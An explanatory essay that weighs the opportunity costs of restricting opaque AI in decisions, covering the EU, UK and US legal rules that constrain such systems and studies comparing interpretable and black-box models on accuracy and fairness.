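# The opportunity costs of restricting AI decision-making

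## What is the opportunity cost of keeping AI out of a decision?

Many laws, ethical codes and public bodies keep artificial intelligence out of decisions that nobody could explain to the people they affect. Suppose a government asks an AI system for a climate policy. The system returns a schedule of carbon prices, grid investments and farm subsidies that, in the ministry's simulations, gives less warming at a lower cost than any plan the staff have drawn up. Nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can explain why it chose that schedule. If the ministry rejects the plan for that reason and adopts its best human plan instead, the opportunity cost of the refusal is the difference in value between the two.

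The dispute over such refusals is fairly recent. In the late 2010s, companies, governments and campaign groups wrote dozens of ethical codes for AI, most of which included some kind of transparency as a principle. Jobin and colleagues reviewed 84 documents and found transparency in 73 of them, according to a summary in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Marketing for Social Good*. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) condensed 47 principles from six of these codes into five principles. Four came from medical ethics, and the fifth, explicability, was new. It holds that people should be able to find out how a system works and that someone should be accountable for the way it works.

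Critics, including Robbins (2019) in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, replied within a year that the principle of explicability gives up performance. London warned in 2019 that doctors who put explainability ahead of accuracy may leave diseases undiagnosed. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, quotes this warning and argues against it. The paper by Floridi and colleagues that made explicability a principle itself warns that fear and "heavy-handed or misconceived regulation" could lead a society to underuse AI, and it calls the result "opportunity costs".

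### Measuring the loss

The opportunity cost of a restriction is the value of the best decision-making method available without the restriction, minus the value of the best method it permits:

opportunity cost = V(best method without the restriction) − V(best method permitted)

V measures the results the decision is meant to produce, such as cancers found or tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided. It excludes the value of accountability, a relationship in which a decision-maker must answer to someone who can question the decision and impose consequences. Accountability is weighed against V, so including it in V as well would count it twice.

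The second term, the baseline, is easy to forget. Suppose a screening programme has 100 cancers to find, and an opaque AI tool finds 90 of them while the permitted method finds 80. The opportunity cost of the restriction is 10 detections, not 90, because the permitted method still finds 80. This is a net figure, because the two methods may find different cancers. Between 10 and 20 patients lose a detection, and up to 10 others gain one.

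Choosing the wrong baseline can inflate the opportunity cost. Suppose a rule bans an opaque tool that finds 90 cancers but permits a simple statistical model that finds 80, while unaided doctors find 70. Comparing the opaque tool with the doctors gives a loss of 20, but the true loss is 10 because the simple model is still available. The opportunity cost also changes when the alternatives do. If someone improves the simple model until it finds 88, the same rule's opportunity cost falls to 2. V must also include the harm of false alarms, since a tool that finds ten more cancers but leads to several hundred needless biopsies may not be the better method.

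On this definition, the cost can never be negative, because every method the rule permits would also be available without it. This holds for the best available methods, but not necessarily for the ones people would choose. Without the rule, a hospital might buy a bad opaque tool, in which case the rule would have prevented a mistake. The formula therefore depends on somebody being able to tell which method is best. That is a reasonable assumption for cancer screening, since doctors eventually learn who had cancer, but a large one for a climate policy.

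If the gap between the methods stays constant, the loss from delay is the yearly loss times the years of waiting. For example, if a programme has 3,000 cancers a year and the better method would detect 10 more in every 100, the programme forgoes 300 detections a year, or 1,200 over a four-year review. If the gap changes, the losses for each year have to be added up. Later screening may recover some of the loss by finding tumours that were missed earlier, though treatment may then be harder. The review may also uncover a fault that makes the wait worthwhile.

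The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank that argues for restraint in AI regulation, defines the opportunity cost more broadly. It counts lost output and the expense of administering a regulation in the short run, and the projects and products that regulation prevents in the long run. These missing inventions could well be the largest loss, but they are also the hardest to check. Nobody can count them, so advocates on either side can make the number as large or as small as they like. The subtraction above is more reliable when both methods already exist.

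### Why people cannot follow some systems

An AI system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, traces opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy. The company behind COMPAS, a program that informs decisions about pre-trial detention in the United States, does not disclose its algorithm. The second is complexity, where a system has too many parts for any one person to understand the whole. The third is specific to machine learning, in which a system derives its own rules from data. The patterns it learns may consist of billions of relations among variables and may not match any idea people already have. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, notes that nothing in such a system is hidden in a purely mathematical sense, because anyone with access can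 inspect every number inside it, but inspecting the numbers does not reveal the reason for an output.

Opacity also depends on who is trying to understand the system. Burrell's earlier scheme, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), included technical illiteracy instead of complexity, and technical illiteracy is a limitation of the reader rather than the machine. In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) calls opacity "shallow" when a bank could find out why its system refused a customer but the customer cannot. He contrasts this with cases where the bank's own analysts do not know why, and with cases where no analyst could know.

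These differences affect the opportunity cost a good deal. If secrecy is the only obstacle, the owner can publish the program and keep using it with the same accuracy on existing cases. After publication, though, applicants might learn to game the system and competitors might copy it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) accepts that these worries are sometimes real, but argues that decision-makers also use them to cover up bias and poor design.

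Publishing the patterns a model has learned does not make them readable, so a rule that requires readability may force people to switch to an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches each output. That model may perform worse. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), governments use black-box systems widely because they do better than simpler models on unstructured data and on data with very many variables.

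### Opaque process, readable plan

An AI system's output can be readable even when nobody can follow the search that produced it. The climate plan in the example is a list of prices, dates and budgets, which economists can criticise line by line and a parliament can amend. If a system instead reset the carbon price every week from thousands of measurements, the government would be adopting the network itself and would have no written plan to debate. A rule against opaque processes excludes both systems, while a rule against opaque outputs excludes only the weekly price-setter.

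Duede describes a case from mathematics in which opacity did no harm. Researchers suspected a link between the geometry of knots and an algebraic property called the signature. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so a link probably existed. They then identified the three measurements that most affected the predictions and used them to form a conjecture. Mathematicians could try to prove it in the ordinary way, and a proof would not rely on the network. Duede argues more generally that opacity is harmless when a system only suggests where to look and separate evidence supports the finding.

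*From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) considers the objection, inspired by Duede, that people trust AlphaFold (an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins) mainly because laboratories can test its predictions. The paper answers that discovery and justification are often intertwined, since scientists must judge during discovery which outputs are reliable enough to pursue. In any case, the climate plan can't be proved like the knot results or tested in a laboratory like the protein predictions. Readers can check whether its budget adds up and whether its measures are lawful, but nobody can find out beforehand whether it will beat the alternatives over several decades.

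### Explanation and justification

People who ask for "reasons" may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation shows how and why a decision was reached. A justification gives reasons that show the decision to be right or permissible, whatever process produced it. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who moves a piece because the board will look more balanced, when the move also happens to be the best one available. The player's reason explains the move but doesn't show that it is good.

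Doctors often use treatments that nobody fully understands. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) give the example of paracetamol, which doctors have used for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. They also compare AI with a trial judge. An appeals court normally reviews whether the judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover what really motivated the judge. They argue that a reliable system can deserve trust without an explanation, provided people can give good moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms.

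A good record is not always enough, though. Robbins observes that if the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, her reputation does not make that right. Statistics about a system support using it in general, but a refused applicant cannot tell from them whether her refusal was one of the errors.

A separate program can also produce a post hoc explanation of an opaque system's output. LIME, for instance, takes one rejected loan application and builds a simple formula that would have rejected it too. Babic and colleagues object that this is a rationalisation. The formula works for applications similar to that one, and another applicant would get a different formula. A rule that accepts such explanations may have a low opportunity cost, because the opaque system stays in use, but people may learn little about what the system did.

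### Advising, deciding and the forms of restriction

The same system can advise a person or make the decision itself. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) imagine an opaque program that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who has to decide what happens next can look at the video and see the mistake, but if the program controls an autonomous weapon, there may be no chance to stop it.

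Advice is safer here, but its value has to be measured by the decisions people make with it, not by the tool's accuracy. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The AI adviser was right 86% of the time. People scored 55.5% without it and 53.9% with it, largely because they stuck to their own answer in 72% of disagreements. Taking the adviser away would therefore not have made their judgments worse. Forbidding the tool to decide alone would have meant forgoing about 30 percentage points of accuracy, if it stayed as accurate. The opportunity cost depends on what the rule forbids. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) mentions a related argument in medicine, that preferring a very accurate black box to a less accurate but interpretable system may reduce the benefit to patients or even harm them.

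Restrictions come in several forms, and they leave different methods in use.

| Restriction | What people may still use | Where a loss can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Human judgment and whatever software the ban leaves alone | The whole gap between the opaque system and these methods |
| Duty to explain | Any system whose decisions someone can explain to the required standard | Better systems that fail the standard; little loss if post hoc explanations pass |
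| Limit to interpretable models | Interpretable models, with or without human judgment | The accuracy gap: the difference in performance between the best opaque system and the best interpretable model on the same task |
| Human sign-off | An opaque system, if a person approves each recommendation before it takes effect | Slower decisions, and good recommendations that the person rejects |
| Delay | The present method, until a date passes or a test succeeds | The yearly loss times the years of waiting |

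The name of a restriction is a poor guide to its opportunity cost. A duty to explain decisions works as a ban wherever nobody can produce the required explanation. The effect of requiring human sign-off, which sounds mild, depends almost entirely on how the person behaves. Buijsman cites a study by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on the task than those with a 75% accurate one.

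## Which rules keep unexplainable AI out of decisions?

Hardly any law bans an AI system simply for being opaque. The main rules in Europe and the United States either restrict decisions made without a person or require the decision-maker to give reasons. They exclude an opaque system only when its user can't meet those conditions. Most of them protect individuals, such as loan applicants, and don't apply to a general policy like a carbon price. The existing law closest to the climate example requires US agencies to give reasons for their regulations.

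### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

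Article 22 of the GDPR bans some fully automated decisions, whether or not the system is opaque. It applies to a ten-line points table that rejects loan applicants by itself, even though anyone could follow the table, but not to a neural network that advises a bank clerk who then makes up her own mind. The opportunity cost therefore comes from putting a person back into the decision, which takes time and may make the result better or worse.

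Companies once had a possible way around the ban: one firm calculated a score and another made the decision. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, largely closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and it maintained that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that this would leave her without an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision and the lender could not explain SCHUFA's score.

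The CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU also called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The judgment concerned a score passed from one company to another, but similar reasoning could well apply to a clerk who approves whatever the computer recommends.

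The ban may not last in this form. The European Commission wants to move away from it and make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text among the member states that appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026. They still have to negotiate the final law with the European Parliament, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

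### What counts as an explanation

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require a company that makes automated decisions of this kind to tell people so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Under Articles 13 and 14 the company must volunteer this information, and Article 15 lets people request it. For years lawyers disagreed about whether these articles gave people a right to an explanation.

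The CJEU settled that it does in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. A court-appointed expert in Vienna thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her score on each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

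The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must give such an explanation however complex its system is. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

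The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This makes the duty much easier to meet with an opaque system. Suppose a neural network rejects an applicant who earns €1,800 a month. The lender can run it again with an income of €2,200 and see whether the decision changes, without understanding how the network works. This explanation is accurate, since it comes from the network's own output, but it doesn't show why income matters so much. If the network uses several hundred pieces of data, many different changes might also reverse the refusal, and the lender can choose which to mention.

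The GDPR's duty to explain therefore makes opaque systems more expensive without banning them, at least if courts accept answers of this kind. If courts insisted on a full account of the principles a large network applied, few companies could provide one, and the duty would effectively ban such systems.

In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, Douglas (2025) argues that fully automated decisions should be limited to interpretable models, because post hoc explanations are too unreliable to help anyone overturn an unfair decision. He would also stop automating predictions about outcomes people can influence through their choices, such as whether a student will drop out or a borrower will default. Douglas accepts that complex models tend to be more accurate, but would use them to study the causes of such outcomes or to show officials how they and their colleagues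 have decided similar cases. His objection to post hoc explanations is convincing against methods like LIME, which build a separate approximation of the system, but weaker against rerunning the actual system with different data.

### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates systems according to their risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including those in employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the administration of justice. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk.

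According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in areas such as policing and border control.

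Article 14 allows opaque systems, because it doesn't require a person to follow how the system reaches each output. A hospital could use an opaque scanner if its staff knew the error rates and could reject the results. The article does make opaque systems more expensive, because somebody has to design the controls and pay the overseers, who may or may not improve the decisions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that they believe significantly harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even when a person makes the final decision. But it requires only "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). A bank might satisfy it by saying that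 a credit model gave the applicant a low score, that her debts were high and that a loan officer then refused her. Since this only requires a description, the article probably excludes very few systems.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will generally cover systems put on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly. But providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

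The human oversight duty therefore does not yet bind anyone, so neither its benefits nor its opportunity cost has begun. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so people may not be able to use the right it grants before December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the amendments as targeted and notes that they left the Act's core obligations unchanged.

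### Looser rules in Britain and short notices in American lending

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since relaxed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22's approach, a ban with exceptions, survives mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature does not exempt it from the safeguards.

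For most decisions, then, a British lender can use an opaque system without finding an exception that allows it. It must still pay for a way to handle complaints and have someone who can reconsider a refusal. British courts may take the two CJEU judgments into account but don't have to follow them, because both came after Britain left the EU.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require a lender that rejects an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or say how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the official commentary on the regulation doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor, such as "length of residence", counted against the applicant.

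Such a notice is easy to produce from a points table. The commentary allows the lender, for example, to list the factors where the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed. A neural network may not give each factor a separate score, so the lender may need a post hoc method to work out which factors mattered. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, warned that lenders must be able to check that such methods are accurate, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. The guidance interpreted a duty in the regulation itself, so lenders would have that duty without the guidance.

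In principle this bans any credit model whose reasons the lender cannot verify, but in practice it is probably closer to an extra cost, because a notice contains only a few phrases, and applicants cannot easily check whether those are true.

### Reasons for regulations written with AI

All these rules concern decisions about particular people. A ministry that adopts an AI system's schedule of carbon prices is not deciding anyone's loan or job application, so neither Article 22 nor the adverse-action notice rules would apply. Climate planning is also not on the AI Act's high-risk list. But a US agency would have to give reasons if it issued the schedule as a regulation.

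Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before it makes or repeals a regulation, and must issue the final version with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts must set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court applied this test to an agency's repeal of a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The agency had explained its doubts about the seatbelts but had not considered requiring airbags alone, so the repeal failed the test. Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time and ignore better ones that its lawyers offer later.

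Under these duties, officials must justify their decisions more than explain how they reached them. Courts rarely investigate how officials actually reached a decision, much as Babic and colleagues observed of appeals courts reviewing a trial judge. An agency could therefore let an opaque system suggest a limit on power station emissions, then defend the limit with evidence that its staff had gathered and understood. However, courts can reject a contrived justification, as the Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) with the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

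The agency would be in a weaker position if the system's output were its main evidence. Since the 1980s, federal appeals courts have required agencies that rely on a computer model to explain its assumptions and methodology. An agency could publish a neural network's data and test results, but would struggle to explain why the network forecast less warming under one schedule than another. It's unclear whether a court would accept a good test record in place of that explanation, and no such record exists for a climate policy.

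Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make US agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend as the Trump administration pursued aggressive deregulation. Agencies need reasons to repeal rules, just as they do to make new ones. Suppose an agency drops a safety inspection because an AI tool marked it as unnecessary. If a court asks why, the agency has to point to something about the inspection, such as evidence that it finds few faults, and not just to the tool's output. If AI also summarises the public comments and drafts the replies, opponents may argue that no official considered their objections. Courts may reject such arguments where officials have checked the work.

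The duty to give reasons makes AI-written regulations harder to adopt, because staff must build a case for them that doesn't rely on the system. If staff can't do that, the duty works as a ban. The duty also depends on who adopts the policy. Congress could pass the same carbon prices as a statute without giving any reasons. The EU treaties require even legislation to state its reasons, but for general measures the EU's Court of Justice accepts a fairly brief account of the situation and the aims. An AI-written climate plan could probably meet that standard.

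### Calls for wider limits

Some politicians want limits that go beyond particular kinds of decision. In a statement from his office on 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a proposal and forbids nothing yet, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The compact's effect on opaque systems would depend on what "control" means. Ministers could still use AI-written plans if they only had to be able to reverse a policy, but perhaps not if they had to understand how the system produced it.

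AI companies were also arguing about whether AI should make important decisions. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The report also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. The three companies are competitors, so their public positions may be partly commercial.

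Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. On that view, AI could presumably draft a climate plan, as long as a parliament or an elected government decided whether to adopt it.

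## How much accuracy is lost when only interpretable models are allowed?

Douglas's proposal to limit fully automated decisions to interpretable models would sacrifice little if those models were as accurate as opaque ones. On data in tables, such as loan applications, interpretable models are often almost as accurate. On images and language, no interpretable model comes near the accuracy of the best opaque systems.

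### Measuring the accuracy gap

To find the accuracy gap between the best opaque system and the best interpretable model, researchers have to measure the accuracy of each. Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, describe the standard method, which is to hold back some data during training and then compare the model's predictions for that data with the true values.

Suppose a bank knows which of 10,000 old loans its customers repaid. It trains several opaque models and several interpretable ones on 7,500 of the loans, trying the same number of settings for each model, and picks the best of each kind. It then tests those two on the other 2,500 loans. If the opaque model predicts 86% of them correctly and the interpretable model 85%, the accuracy gap is one percentage point.

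Unequal effort on the models being compared can make it look as if there is an accuracy gap when there isn't one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, asks whether anyone would think it fair to compare a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 neural network.

The gap can also be negative, because the interpretable model sometimes wins. A rule that allows only interpretable models then costs nothing, since the best method is still legal. If accuracy is all that matters and these are the only two methods available:

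opportunity cost = the accuracy gap if it is positive, and 0 otherwise

### Why simple models often do well

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, usually a table with columns for things like age or income. She argues that when such data is properly prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

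One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the models and then finding and correcting mistakes in the data. Its most accurate models were simple.

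Rudin also reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a similar finding by Hand from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That may not be close enough if it means finding 81 cancers where the best tool finds 90.

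Simple models probably do so well because of noise. Suppose a lender knows only its applicants' incomes and debts, and 70% of those with a particular income and debt repay. A model that predicts repayment for all of them is right 70% of the time, and no model, however complex, can do better with the same information. A neural network and a short list of rules may both reach that limit.

Researchers call the set of models that do about equally well on a dataset the Rashomon set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that, under suitable assumptions, a large Rashomon set guarantees that a simpler and still accurate model exists. If all possible models were laid out on a map, with similar ones close together, a large patch of good models would probably include a simple one, while a tiny patch might not. This only works if simple models are spread widely enough that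 most complex models have one nearby.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain how noise enlarges the set of models that do about equally well. When outcomes are noisy, a model's measured performance varies more from sample to sample, and complex models tend to learn accidents of the training data. Analysts respond by choosing from a simpler family of models, in which a larger share belong to this set.

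The argument is much weaker where there is little noise. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) acknowledges that the Rashomon effect may be weaker for such problems, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct cases where the Rashomon set is extremely small. For example, people nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so noise does not explain why a model is right only 70% of the time.

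### Comparisons on tables of data

Researchers at INSEAD, a business school, and the University of Antwerp compared models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The opaque models included neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The interpretable ones were decision trees, rule lists and simple formulas, limited to seven elements because people can keep only about seven things in mind. The best opaque model beat the best interpretable one on 69% of the datasets. The difference was small on most datasets, but the opaque models won by a very large margin on a few, and the interpretable models won easily on a few others.

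*Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an article in the school's own magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, says companies could use an interpretable model "without sacrificing accuracy" on almost 70% of the datasets. That might be true if small losses don't count, but on a strict count it holds for only 31%. The researchers also picked the winning models by their scores on the test data, which slightly favours whichever type had more models entered, often the opaque type.

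Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested a kind of interpretable model that is more flexible than one limited to seven elements, the generalised additive model (GAM). A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. In a loan model, one curve might show how many points an applicant earns at each level of income, and another how many she loses as her debts rise. A clerk could work out her score by reading the points off both printed curves and adding them up.

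Kruschel and colleagues compared seven GAMs with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs with different settings, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Two of the seven common models were themselves interpretable, as Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, so the comparison included five opaque models. The finding means that opaque models don't always perform better, though they could still do so on particular datasets.

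Dimitriadis and colleagues built a GAM that also handles pairs of features, so debt can count for more when income is low. On a collection of 300 datasets, it ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories, with scores comparable to those of the leading methods. But such a model with 20 features can have 20 curves and 190 surfaces, one for each pair. Few people could follow how these 210 parts add up to one refusal, even though each curve is easy to read by itself. Some of the recent progress in closing the gap may therefore come from a loose definition of "interpretable".

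The same model, a GAM, lost less accuracy on unfamiliar cases than LightGBM, a leading opaque method. The researchers removed a region from the training data and tested both models on it. The GAM's loss was smaller on 18 of 22 datasets. However, two datasets account for more than half of its average advantage, and the researchers had excluded others where both models failed or both did very well, so the result is better evidence that the GAM loses less accuracy than of how much less it loses.

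*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, but their advantage narrowed over time. This comparison probably understates the accuracy lost by requiring interpretable models, because neural networks are not the strongest opaque models for tabular data. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), gradient-boosted decision trees such as LightGBM generally outperform them.

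The loss of accuracy also depends on which interpretable model people use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. A type of GAM and a method that searches for a formula were usually the most accurate at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two categories, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict from a dataset's features which method would do best. A company would therefore have to try several methods, and a regulator that approved only one could cause a larger loss than necessary.

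### Accuracy on the cases that matter

Models with similar overall accuracy can differ in accuracy on the cases people act on. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) studied two public policy problems. One was to find Portuguese students at risk of failing, when a school could tutor only a quarter of them. The other was to find houses worth at least $645,000 in King County, Washington, when tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of all houses.

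In both cases the overall accuracy of the best opaque and best interpretable models differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then looked only at the quarter of cases that each model ranked highest. For the students there was still no gap, but for the houses the best opaque model was right 85% of the time and the best interpretable one 78%. If assessors in a county with 10,000 houses inspected the 2,500 ranked highest, using the opaque model would mean 175 more correct selections.

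Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the models. They recruited 168 participants for each problem, who worked in education for the first and in property for the second. Participants had to predict a model's output and name its most important feature. On average, they did no better with interpretable models than with opaque ones, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the feature at the top was the most important, which wasn't always true.

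This is a problem for anyone who would accept lower accuracy in return for understanding. But the opaque model that participants used was a random forest, which was right 78% of the time on the top quarter, the same as the decision tree. They never used the opaque model that did so well on houses. The tasks also measured whether people knew what a model would do, not whether they could check how it reached a decision. An auditor with a week might learn much more from a decision tree than a participant who spent about ten minutes on the whole survey.

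### Simple rules and fairness

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that simplicity can make a model less fair, though many people expect simple models to be fairer because they are easier to inspect for bias. The paper considers a decision-maker who ranks applicants and admits those at the top. Applicants with the same features are equally good whichever group they belong to, but fewer members of a disadvantaged group have the features that make an applicant strong.

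Kleinberg and Mullainathan call an admission rule simple if it sorts applicants into categories by some features, ignores the rest, and scores everyone in a category at that category's average quality. Short decision trees work like this. They measure a rule's efficiency by the average quality of the people it admits, and its equity by the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group. They proved that for every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both measures however many people are admitted, and strictly better on both for some number of places.

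They give the example of a college that stops reading application essays. Suppose 50 advantaged and 50 disadvantaged students apply for 10 places. Thirty of the advantaged students and ten of the disadvantaged students have strong essays. Students with strong essays have a quality of 90, and the others have a quality of 50.

| How the college fills its 10 places | Average quality | Share from the disadvantaged group |
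|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots among everyone | 66 | 50% |
| Admits the ten disadvantaged students with strong essays | 90 | 100% |
| Draws lots among all 40 students with strong essays | 90 | 25% |
| Ignores essays and draws lots among advantaged students | 74 | 0% |

Admitting the ten disadvantaged students with strong essays improves both efficiency and equity over the simple lottery. The proof shows that any simple rule can be improved in a similar way. Some category must contain disadvantaged applicants who are better than its average or advantaged applicants who are worse, and moving the former up the ranking or the latter down improves both.

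But the theorem doesn't show that the most accurate system is fairer than a simple one. If the college reads every essay and admits students on quality alone, the disadvantaged group's share falls from 50% to 25%. The rule that improves both measures treats students with equally good essays differently because of their group, which the law may forbid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan also proved that simple rules create a reason to discriminate. When a college reads the essays, knowing a student's group adds no information about quality. If it stops reading them, a college that cares only about quality would favour the advantaged group, because the average advantaged applicant (74) looks better than the average disadvantaged one (58).

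The theorem is about rules that put different people in the same category, so it doesn't directly apply to a GAM that gives each of them a separate score. It also compares simple rules with applicants' true quality, which a real model can only estimate.

### What a retailer would lose

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimated how much profit a shop would lose by using simple rules to choose who gets a coupon. He used a 2003 experiment in which an electronics shop posted a $10 coupon to a random half of the 176,961 customers on its list. From the results, he estimated the shop's profit under different rules.

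The interpretable rule had to fit into a sentence that a shop assistant could say to a customer. The best rule with three clauses picked two groups to receive a coupon: people who bought a lot at Christmas but spent little in spring, and people who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. Its expected profit was $2.80 per customer, compared with $3.03 for the best opaque rule, a neural network. Requiring an interpretable rule therefore cost the shop 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of its profit. Sending everyone a coupon would have earned $2.42 per customer.

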